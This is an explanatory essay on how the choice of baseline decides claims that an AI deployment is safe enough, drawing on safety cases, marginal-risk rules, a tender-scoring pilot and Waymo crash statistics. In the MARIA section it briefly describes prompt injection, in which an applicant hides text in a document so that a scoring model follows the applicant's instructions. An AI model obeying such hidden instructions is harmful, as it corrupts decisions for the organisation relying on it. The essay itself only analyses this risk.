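# How the choice of baseline shapes claims that an AI deployment is safe enough

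## What a safety comparison is and how its baseline can decide it

A claim that an AI system is safe enough to use is usually a comparison. A robotaxi company compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. A hospital compares a diagnostic program with its radiologists. The developer of a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) looks at what an attacker could do with the model that they could not already do with a search engine. The baseline is whatever the AI system is compared with. The same error rate can pass against one baseline and fail against another, so the error rate alone can't show whether the system is safe enough. Much of the disagreement over whether a deployment is safe is therefore about which baseline to use.

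### Safety cases and "safe enough"

Engineers in dangerous industries set out such claims in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its scope is the conditions under which the argument holds (for a robotaxi, perhaps one city in dry weather). Its objectives are the requirements the system must meet to count as safe enough, and its arguments connect these objectives to evidence such as test results or accident records. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

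*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, it spread after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that companies could follow fixed design rules without thinking through the safety of the whole system.

AI developers have taken up safety cases only recently and with reservations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases so far miss much of the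 point. The argument in them is mostly that a finished model did nothing dangerous in tests, whereas an aerospace engineer would point to decisions made throughout the design.

Someone has to write the objectives of a safety case, since a measured error rate does not supply them. One option is a fixed ceiling on risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The alternative is a comparative objective, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver, which Buhl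 and colleagues call common in safety cases for autonomous vehicles. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI developers increasingly reason comparatively, and that their baselines differ from company to company.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and exposure

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a system, compared with nothing. In the simplest case it is a product:

absolute risk = exposure × chance of a harmful event per unit of exposure × average harm per event

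Exposure is the amount of activity over which the harm accumulates, such as miles driven, tasks completed or people using a product. It is easy to overlook when harm is reported as a rate, such as crashes per million miles, because the rate divides it out. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that accidents such as harmful health advice from a model are likely to increase with the number of users. A chatbot can therefore do more harm each year without getting worse if more people use it.

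Marginal risk is the difference that the new system makes. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework from the Australian research group CSIRO's Data61, define it by subtraction:

marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

A negative result means that the new system reduces risk. Chen and colleagues use "risk" to cover safety, privacy, fairness, cost and several other items, so the result can be negative for one item and positive for another. They call one system better only if it is no worse on any item being compared and better on at least one. If the results conflict, they call the two systems incomparable.

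Subtracting the baseline's risk also hides how risky the deployment is overall. The marginal risk is zero whenever the new process is as safe as the one it replaces, even if both are very dangerous.

### The baselines in use

Six kinds of baseline turn up again and again, in cases as far apart as cars and chatbots.

- Typical humans: the average record of the people who do the job now, as when a robotaxi company uses human crashes per million miles.
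- Careful humans: somebody who does the job as it ought to be done, for example an attentive, sober driver who keeps to the speed limit.
- Existing software: the program that the AI system would replace, such as a bank's rule-based fraud filter.
- The world without the model: what people could already do by other means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judge models that anyone can download this way, and count only the misuse risk beyond that of closed models or of older tools such as web search.
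- Earlier or rival models: the developer's last release or a competitor's product, as when a company tests a new chatbot against the version it replaces (the use of rivals' models is in dispute).
- No deployment: the task goes undone, as when a clinic decides against a symptom-checking chatbot and leaves patients' night-time questions unanswered.

"The world without the model" is ambiguous, because other models may already be in that world. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two baselines. The pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, often one with only the technology of 2023, while the post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline applied.

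### An invented example: approving invoices

In an invented case, a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and wants an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with software tools, to approve them. The agent makes 4 costly errors per 10,000 invoices. A typical clerk makes 6, a clerk with a second reviewer makes 2, and the old script, a simple program that matches invoices to purchase orders, makes 10. The firm could also process no invoices, which would prevent wrong payments but delay payments to suppliers.

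Suppose for now that all these figures are exact and that the agent passes if it makes no more errors than the baseline. This simple acceptance rule resembles the GAMAB principle ("globally at least as good") in European transport regulation.

| Baseline | Costly errors per 10,000 invoices | Agent's marginal risk (agent makes 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clerk | 6 | −2 | Passes |
| Clerk with a second reviewer | 2 | +2 | Fails |
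| Old script | 10 | −6 | Passes |
| No processing | 0 (suppliers paid late) | +4 | Fails |

The agent is the same in every row. An advocate of deploying it would compare it with the script, an opponent would compare it with the reviewed clerk, and both would be reporting the figures correctly.

The zero in the last row is somewhat misleading because the table counts only wrong payments. If late payments also count as a harm, the agent is worse than no processing on wrong payments but better on late ones, so the two are incomparable by Chen and colleagues' rule. To rank them, someone has to decide how many late payments are as bad as one wrong payment.

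A change in exposure can also overturn a favourable comparison. Suppose faster approval leads departments to order more, and the firm now gets 20,000 invoices a month of the same average size. The agent makes 8 errors a month where a clerk used to make 6. It is still safer per invoice, but the firm loses more money than before. Whether those extra losses count against the agent depends on whether the extra orders would have come anyway.

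### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about which row the firm should use tend to mix up what would happen otherwise, what others are entitled to expect, and what anyone can measure. Adding some history to the example shows how these differ. The script has been running for three years. Before that, clerks did the work, and the firm's auditors checked a sample of their approvals. The firm's contracts promise suppliers that two people look at every payment, but the firm has not done this since it started using the script.

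Using what would happen otherwise as the baseline requires a prediction. If the firm turns the agent down, the script keeps running, so the baseline is 10 errors and the agent prevents 6 of them. This baseline is the natural choice for anyone who cares about consequences, and it depends on facts about the firm rather than the agent. If the finance director had already found the money for a clerk and a reviewer, the baseline would be 2 errors, and deploying the agent would do harm.

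A baseline set by what people are entitled to expect is a norm. The suppliers were promised two-person checks, so their baseline is the clerk with a reviewer, and the agent fails against it. The firm's three years of putting up with a bad script don't weaken the suppliers' claim. If they did, a company could lower its own standard by neglect. But if the firm rejects the agent on these grounds and changes nothing else, the script stays, and so do its 10 errors. A norm can show that the agent falls short without showing that rejecting it would improve anything.

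The firm will probably choose the baseline for which it already has data. Nobody ever checked the script's individual approvals, and the firm has not had a second reviewer for years, but the auditors' samples of the clerks' work are still on file. So the report to the board will probably compare the agent with a typical clerk, and the agent will pass. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the error rates are estimated from samples. A system whose true rate was 6 errors per 10,000 would make 4 or fewer in more than a quarter of trials of that size. To tell a rate of 4 from a rate of 6 with the usual statistical safeguards, the firm would need roughly 200,000 checked invoices on each side, or more than a year and a half of its business.

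Real evaluators meet the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues describe an organisation in which two people independently score each application and a third steps in when the scores are too far apart. The team wants to replace one of the two scorers with a language model. No record exists of which past scores were correct, and staff may resist any attempt to find out. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the human pair carries tolerable risk, and they compare the systems on properties a computer can calculate from the outputs, such as how consistent the scores are. This is workable, and they acknowledge that people usually judge an existing process acceptable because it has not failed badly yet or because nothing better is available. But the human pair then becomes the standard the new system has to meet because the records are missing, and nobody has argued that it is the right standard.

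Frontier AI policy also mixes the prediction with the norm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a capability threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Although the word suggests a prediction, the 2023 baseline makes more sense as a norm, a limit on the danger the public should have to face, because withholding a new model would not bring that world back. A prediction of what an attacker would do today without the new model would have to include every model the attacker can already get.

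### Why developers favour relative claims

The absolute probability of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate because, as Williams and colleagues note, catastrophes are rare, they depend on context, and there is little empirical evidence to base a number on. For example, Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case uses a ceiling of one in ten million per year on the probability that an AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system stayed under that ceiling.

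Nuclear engineers face similarly tiny numbers, but they can often estimate them from the historical failure rates of individual components. Frontier AI developers have no such history, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. AI developers' risk estimates are more qualitative, and any numbers in them often come from consulting experts.

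A comparison avoids part of this problem. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack equals the number of people who try multiplied by the chance that each attempt succeeds. Nobody knows how many people try. But if an experiment shows that people with the model succeed twice as often as people with a search engine, then the model doubles the risk, provided the same number of people try in both cases. The argument fails if the model also leads more people to try. It also gives only a ratio. Doubling a risk of one in a billion adds far less risk than doubling a risk of one in a hundred, and we can't tell which has happened without some idea of the absolute level. Marginal risk in the strict sense, as a difference, therefore still depends on absolute risk, more than its popularity suggests. The experiment does show the direction of the change, which is enough for some decisions.

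Anthropic's 2026 policy gives a reason to consider marginal risk besides ease of measurement. The company explains that it had previously committed to bringing its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now reasons that society's risk depends on all developers together, and that one company pausing alone could leave the world less safe if the others carried on with weaker protections. Whether this counterfactual argument is right doesn't depend on how hard the probabilities are to estimate. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company's new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are still to assess overall risk as well as marginal risk.

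## Rules that turn a comparison into a decision

Once an evaluator has chosen a baseline, there are two figures to compare, one for the AI system and one for the baseline. People who accept both figures can still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they may apply different rules to them. Write R_AI for the risk of the AI system and R_B for the risk of the baseline. Four rules are common:

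- Risk difference: accept if R_AI − R_B ≤ d, where d is the largest increase in risk the decision-maker will allow.
- Risk ratio: accept if R_AI / R_B ≤ r, where r is the largest multiple of the old risk the decision-maker will allow.
- Fixed ceiling: accept if R_AI ≤ c, whatever the risk of the alternatives.
- Non-inferiority test: accept if the upper confidence bound of R_AI − R_B is below δ. The bound is the highest value of the difference that fits the data reasonably well. The margin δ is the largest amount by which the new system may be worse than the old one and still pass.

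Only the fixed ceiling works without R_B. Only the non-inferiority test, as written here, allows for the fact that evaluators estimate risks from samples.

### When the difference and the ratio disagree

With d = 0 and r = 1, the difference rule and the ratio rule always give the same answer, since both require the AI system to be no riskier than the baseline. They can give different answers if the decision-maker accepts some increase in risk, perhaps because the new system is cheaper.

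Suppose a vendor offers the invoice-processing firm a cheaper agent than the one it first considered. About 95 per cent of the firm's invoices come from regular suppliers, and clerks rarely get these wrong. The rest come from new suppliers, and clerks get these wrong much more often. Across both groups, clerks make 6 errors per 10,000 invoices. The firm will accept up to 5 extra errors per 10,000 under the difference rule, or up to 20 per cent more under the ratio rule.

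| Invoices from | Clerk's errors per 10,000 | Cheaper agent's errors per 10,000 | Difference (limit +5) | Ratio (limit 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular suppliers | 2 | 6 | +4, passes | 3.0, fails |
| New suppliers | 82 | 90 | +8, fails | 1.1, passes |

Under the difference rule the firm would use the agent only for regular suppliers, and under the ratio rule only for new ones. If every error costs the same, the firm's extra losses are proportional to the difference in error rates multiplied by the number of invoices. At 10,000 invoices a month, the agent would add 3.8 errors on the 9,500 invoices from regular suppliers and 0.4 on the 500 from new ones. The ratio rule blocks the more expensive use here, but only because so many invoices come from regular suppliers. If both groups sent equal numbers of invoices, new suppliers would account for more of the extra errors, and the ratio rule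 would still allow the agent for them because the ratios would be the same.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits on how much harm a developer may risk causing. Where AI adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks, they think the limit should usually apply to the increase that the AI causes, and that evaluators should state this increase in absolute terms. Their example is that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Sharks kill a handful of people a year, so 5 per cent more is less than one extra death. The increase is still a marginal risk, because "absolute" refers to the unit (extra deaths, or percentage points of probability).

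This seems right about how bad an outcome is, but an evaluator whose experiments yield only a ratio needs more information to apply it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that where AI worsens an existing risk, somebody has to estimate that risk before setting the threshold. For dangers that would not exist without AI, such as an AI system escaping human control, R_B is zero. The difference then equals R_AI, so a limit on marginal risk is the same as a ceiling on R_AI, and the ratio is undefined.

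They also warn that the baseline itself needs a clear definition. For many AI risks, it is unclear whether to use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. With a post-AI baseline, it is also unclear whether to count a company's own systems or only its competitors', and whether to count systems that competitors are expected to release. If companies counted expected releases, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

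### Allowing for sampling error

Suppose the firm tests its original agent and a clerk on 10,000 invoices each and finds 4 errors and 6 errors. The observed difference is −2. A standard approximation, which is rough for counts this small, gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of

−2 + 1.645 × √(4 + 6) ≈ +3.2 errors per 10,000.

Although the agent did better in the test, it could plausibly be worse than the clerk by up to about 3 errors per 10,000. It passes with a margin of 5 and fails with a margin of 1. If the firm checked 50,000 invoices on each side and found the same error rates, this upper bound would drop to about 0.3 errors per 10,000, and the agent would pass with either margin.

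With a margin of zero, an agent exactly as good as the clerk would fail about 95 per cent of the time, however many invoices the firm checked, so the test needs some margin to give equally good agents a reasonable chance of passing. The size of that margin is a value judgement. A margin of 5 on a clerk's rate of 6 would admit an agent that makes nearly twice as many errors, and if that agent then becomes the baseline for its successor, standards can slip further each time. Drug trials use the same test, and statisticians try to set the margin small enough that a drug that only just passes would still beat a placebo. Few AI evaluations have a comparable reference point for setting the margin.

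### Rules from older industries

For decades, transport and nuclear regulators have had to decide whether systems are safe enough, and people who write safety cases for automated vehicles borrow several of their rules.

GAMAB, which the first invoice table roughly followed, is the difference rule with d = 0, applied to a whole system. It permits trade-offs because it compares safety "globally" (the name stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*). A driverless metro could cause more injuries at the doors if it prevented at least as much harm on the track. Descriptions of the rule differ. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the baseline as existing or previous systems, whereas Ziosi and colleagues give it as the existing state of the art. These standards differ for an operator with an ageing fleet, since a new bus can be safer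 than the operator's old ones and still less safe than the best on sale.

French law applies a rule similar to GAMAB to automated road transport. According to the French ecology ministry, the overall level of safety for users, operating staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to the existing level. But the newest systems, which most need checking, may have nothing to be compared with. Under the *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* from STRMTG, the French state agency that oversees the safety of such systems, the operator must carry out a detailed risk analysis for innovative equipment that has no acceptable reference system and no standard covering the whole of it.

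Positive risk balance comes from *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of the German Ethics Commission, which the transport minister appointed to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving vehicles. The commission concluded that the state could not justify licensing automated systems unless they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This is slightly stricter than GAMAB, under which a tie is enough. If the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the technology off the road. But the commission did not treat a positive balance as sufficient. It also said the technology should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and it forbade offsetting one victim against another in unavoidable accidents, a point that critics of net risk take further.

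The word "promised" creates a problem, because a regulator has to decide before the cars have driven enough to show whether the promise holds. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) focuses on this problem. It also points out that people usually state the balance in deaths alone, although injuries matter too, and that a national fatality rate is a poor baseline for a car that drives only in certain conditions. Naming the baseline also doesn't settle which quantity to compare. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, found that the UN and EU rules define an "unreasonable" risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven vehicle, but don't define "risk" or "safety".

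ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace the rule to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Regulators typically apply it between two thresholds. They accept no risk above the upper one and require nothing further below the lower one. Suppose the invoice firm could add an automatic check to its agent that costs €3,000 a month and prevents two €1,000 errors in that time. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check. Under ALARP the firm would probably have to buy it, even though the agent already outperforms the clerk, because €3,000 is not grossly more than €2,000. Critics complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague, and that the rule can stifle innovation and lead to harmful caution.

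Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule from railway engineering, limits the risk to an individual. Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, lists it beside ALARP as a way of judging whether a risk is acceptable. Engineers start from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, older children and young teenagers, which is usually put at 2 per 10,000 a year. A new technical system must not noticeably raise that rate. The customary limit on the added risk is a twentieth of the rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year, because a person is exposed to many technical systems at once.

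| Rule | Accept if | Baseline needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | overall risk is no higher than the existing system's | Yes, an existing system |
| Positive risk balance | harm is lower than with human driving | Yes, human drivers |
| ALARP | further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth | No, but the operator must know what safer versions are possible |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | the added risk to any one person stays under a fixed limit | No, since the limit is already a number |

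Even the rules without a baseline depend partly on comparison. Minimum endogenous mortality is a ceiling that engineers derived from a death rate. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators often choose ceilings by looking at the risks people accept in other industries or in daily life, such as driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. Most regulators appear to have copied limits from elsewhere. Even so, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

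A ceiling also means little unless it is clear which harms it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. An AI developer that set the same ceiling separately for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would allow three times the risk of one that set it for all three combined.

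Koessler and colleagues do not want a risk threshold to decide a release by itself, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before the developer must add safeguards.

### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answers

All of these rules assume that someone can measure harm or error. MARIA, the framework from Chen and colleagues, is for cases where this isn't possible. They give four reasons why correct answers may be missing. Some are unknowable. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on bail. Others arrive late, such as when an approved vendor's fraud is discovered years afterwards. Some take too much expert time to establish, and others would be easy to collect but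 the organisation prefers not to collect them.

MARIA replaces correctness with three kinds of largely automatic measure. Predictability is how stable a system's answers are when evaluators repeat or rephrase the question. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. For "interaction dominance", the two systems play games against each other with automatic scoring, such as trying to change each other's stated beliefs. Evaluators may use one kind of measure or all three. The procedure has fifteen steps in four phases:

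1. Setup. Evaluators define the scope, acknowledge that right answers are unavailable and write down their assumptions, for instance that neither system learned from the other's outputs. They gather realistic cases, name the baseline and choose measures. If they can afford a few expert checks, they save them for the most critical cases.
2. Comparison. Both systems process identical inputs. The evaluators calculate the chosen measures and look for places where the systems diverge systematically.
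3. Calibration. They repeat trials to see whether the measures are themselves stable, and correct for biases that come from the sampling or the scoring. They then study the cases where the systems disagree most, using the games there if they chose them, and record whether each assumption held.
4. Aggregation. They convert the measures to scales on which higher is better, combine them, and report how far the result depends on the choice of measures. Conflicting results again make the two systems incomparable. Finally they publish the assumptions, settings and methods.

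The procedure makes an organisation write down its assumptions, and it can identify cases that need human review. It is more doubtful that it measures risk. Chen and colleagues treat a more consistent system as less risky, but a program that gave every application three out of five would be perfectly consistent. Winning a persuasion game shows only that a system is persuasive. Chen and colleagues also describe capability as a potential for harm if left uncontrolled, yet the final scales count higher performance as better.

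A trial applied the framework's first two phases to a process in which two people score each application, replacing one person with a language model. The model scored every application ten times. Both the human and the AI reviewers were stable, but they scored at systematically different levels, and people agreed with the AI less than they agreed with each other. Reviews were faster, but scores shifted slightly in ways that might favour large vendors. Using the model also made prompt injection possible, where an applicant hides text in a document to make the AI follow the applicant's instructions. By the framework's test, a process that is faster but has less agreement is incomparable with the old one. The framework also assumes that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, an assumption that needs testing because prompt injection is possible.

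### A tender evaluation that passed

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), four of whom also worked on MARIA, use the same idea to reach a decision. Their case is a government pilot in which the AI model GPT-4o replaces one of two people who independently score suppliers' bids. The team gave the model the bid and the scoring criteria but did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. They had a human–human pair and an AI–human pair assess 200 synthetic tenders. The human pair's scores were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time on average, and the mixed pair's 2.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude from this difference of −0.2 percentage points and an acceptance threshold of 5 per cent that the organisation can safely adopt the AI-based process.

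The percentages have no stated denominator. If each tender counted once, reviewers would have disagreed on 6 of the 200 tenders at 3.0 per cent, but on 5.6 at 2.8 per cent, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number. The figures may be averages over several criteria or several pairs of reviewers, or they may measure how far apart the scores were. On the simplest reading, the two processes differ by less than half a tender.

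A gap that small can't show an improvement. If there were 200 independent observations on each side, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the difference would be about +2.6 percentage points, so the mixed pair could plausibly be inconsistent almost twice as often as the human pair. If the reviewers had scored five criteria per tender, giving 1,000 independent observations on each side, the bound would still be about +1.0 percentage points. Both pairs assessed the same tenders, so matching the results case by case might narrow these ranges, but that would require the individual results.

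The data could still support the weaker claim that the mixed pair is not much worse, which is what a non-inferiority test checks. But that conclusion depends on the margin, and a margin of 5 percentage points is larger than the human pair's entire disagreement rate of 3.0%. With 200 tenders on each side, a mixed pair that disagreed on 9, 50% more than the human pair's 6, would also have passed.

Lee and colleagues use the 5 per cent inconsistently. In their general pattern, it is a margin for the difference between the two systems. When they report the result, they instead compare the mixed pair's own rate of 2.8 per cent with it, which makes it a fixed ceiling and makes the human pair unnecessary. They report that the rate is below this threshold with 95 per cent confidence. If each tender counted once, that claim would also be doubtful, because an exact calculation for 5 or 6 disagreements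 in 200 gives an upper bound slightly above 5 per cent.

More data would fix the statistics but not the problem with measuring agreement. Suppose both human reviewers overlook the same weakness, say an unrealistic delivery date, in 10 out of 100 bids. An AI that also overlooks it will agree with its human partner and pass, while an AI that always notices it will disagree on those 10 bids and look much riskier than the person it replaces. Agreement between two reviewers is evidence that they are correct only if there is an independent reason to think one of them is right.

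When the two reviewers disagree about a bid, they discuss it or a third person moderates. A second reviewer who always agreed with the first would reduce the inconsistency rate to zero but would never catch a mistake. The inconsistency rate, which Lee and colleagues use to measure risk, is therefore partly a measure of how often the safeguard operates.

Lee and colleagues' template calls for an argument that the baseline is suitable, but they omit it here because procurement policy already accepts review by two people. That policy gives the human pair official standing, but it is not evidence of how often two people choose the wrong supplier. Lee and colleagues define risk to include security, fairness, privacy and several other items, but they report figures only for inconsistency. Synthetic bids are also a weak test of security, since no real bidder is trying to win a contract by hiding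 instructions in them.

One advantage of synthetic bids is that whoever writes them can plant faults, such as a missing insurance certificate or a total that doesn't add up, and count how many each pair finds. The right answers would be known for at least those faults, but the comparison didn't use this advantage.

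## Human driving records as the baseline

Human error is better recorded in driving than in almost any other work an AI system might take over. US police forces have filed crash reports for decades, and highway agencies estimate how many miles people drive. Even so, three organisations reached very different verdicts in the summer of 2026 on Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In July, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often per mile than people did. In August the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called Waymo 5.5 times worse than a human driver. In September Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The verdicts differ mostly because the organisations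 counted different things and compared their counts with different baselines.

### Building the benchmark

A human benchmark is a number of crashes divided by a number of miles, and both are harder to settle than they look.

An evaluator must first decide what counts as a crash. US rules require robotaxi companies to report incidents that no ordinary driver would mention. Until June 2025 the rules covered almost any contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. Only 22 per cent met this standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

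The only cars with no human driver or remote operator recorded were Waymo's, and Teoh and colleagues kept 64 of those cars' 372 incidents. The cars had covered 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers. If the researchers had kept all 372 incidents, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4, roughly 80 per cent above the human rate instead of 68 per cent below it. The 64 include 39 doubtful cases, which the researchers kept to avoid overstating the robotaxis' safety. Without those cases, Waymo's rate would fall to 0.5 per million miles, 88 per cent below the human rate.

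The human baseline also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company counts its own vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number would nearly halve the human rate and make any robotaxi look much worse than it is.

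The next step is to match the place and the type of road. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and the Waymo miles in these comparisons exclude them. Including freeways in the human benchmark would make its crash rate too low, which would again count against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues leave freeways out of the human figures, as does Waymo.

The two benchmarks differ in how they account for location within a city. Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive, so if a tenth of its miles are in one district, that district supplies a tenth of the benchmark. This tends to raise the benchmark, because robotaxis spend a lot of time in dense areas, where people crash more. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanised area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland. If Waymo's cars drive in the harder parts of that area, the broader benchmark is too low for a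 fair comparison.

Neither method adjusts for every difference between robotaxi and human driving. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data don't show the time of day. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark crash rate is too low for them. Speed could bias the comparison in the other direction. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes (though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human ones). If Waymo's cars also do more of their driving on slow streets, where collisions hurt people less, the comparison makes them look better on injuries than it should.

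Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its injury benchmark by dividing the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Too large a correction makes the robotaxi look safer than it is, and too small a one does the opposite. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on it. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those benchmarks are probably too low. Teoh and colleagues address the same mismatch by removing minor robotaxi incidents instead of adding unreported human ones. Either approach is defensible, but an evaluator who used both would correct twice for the same problem and bias the comparison in the robotaxi's favour.

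Whether a human benchmark should include older, less well-equipped cars depends on the question it is meant to answer. Waymo's cars are much newer than the average American car, which is more than twelve years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Old cars raise the human crash rate, so including them exaggerates the robotaxi's advantage if the question is whether its software drives better than a person would in a similar car. They belong in the benchmark if the question is how robotaxis affect safety on today's roads. Waymo says it is answering the second question.

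Evaluators calculate injury rates per mile, but robotaxis drive many of their miles with nobody on board. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with passengers inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so empty miles lower the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain much of the result.

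A per-mile crash rate also doesn't show how many miles will be driven. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so each robotaxi mile has to replace about 0.18 of a human-driven mile to avoid adding injuries. Waymo uses the wrong break-even point when it argues that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80 per cent. Robotaxis that mostly replaced private cars could drive five times as far as those cars and still reduce injuries. But even a small increase in traffic would add injuries if nearly all the passengers would otherwise have taken the train and the robotaxis drove empty between trips.

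### Where Waymo's 82 per cent comes from

Waymo's method comes from a series of papers by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues. Their 2024 study covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, but only 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The measured difference between the same cars and human drivers therefore depended on which crashes were counted.

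The September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. Waymo states that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. At a reduction of 82.12 per cent, this implies 841 / 0.8212 ≈ 1,024 expected crashes and 183 observed ones. The expected crashes are calculated rather than counted, and multiplying Waymo's local benchmarks by its mileage shows which cities they come from.

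| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |

San Francisco has 30 per cent of the miles and 54 per cent of the expected crashes, so the headline result depends heavily on that city's benchmark, which is also the least settled. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate in the San Francisco area at 1.28 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography, since Waymo's benchmark reflects the dense parts of the city where its cars drive, while the other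 figure covers the whole urban area. Data quality may also contribute, because California's crash records often lack coordinates and Teoh and colleagues had to match many of them to the area by place name.

The San Francisco benchmark was 7.91 in an earlier version of Waymo's data and has since fallen by 15 per cent. A benchmark based on where the fleet drives will change as the fleet spreads into quieter districts, even if human drivers don't change. Methods can change too, and Waymo (2025) records when they do in its public release notes.

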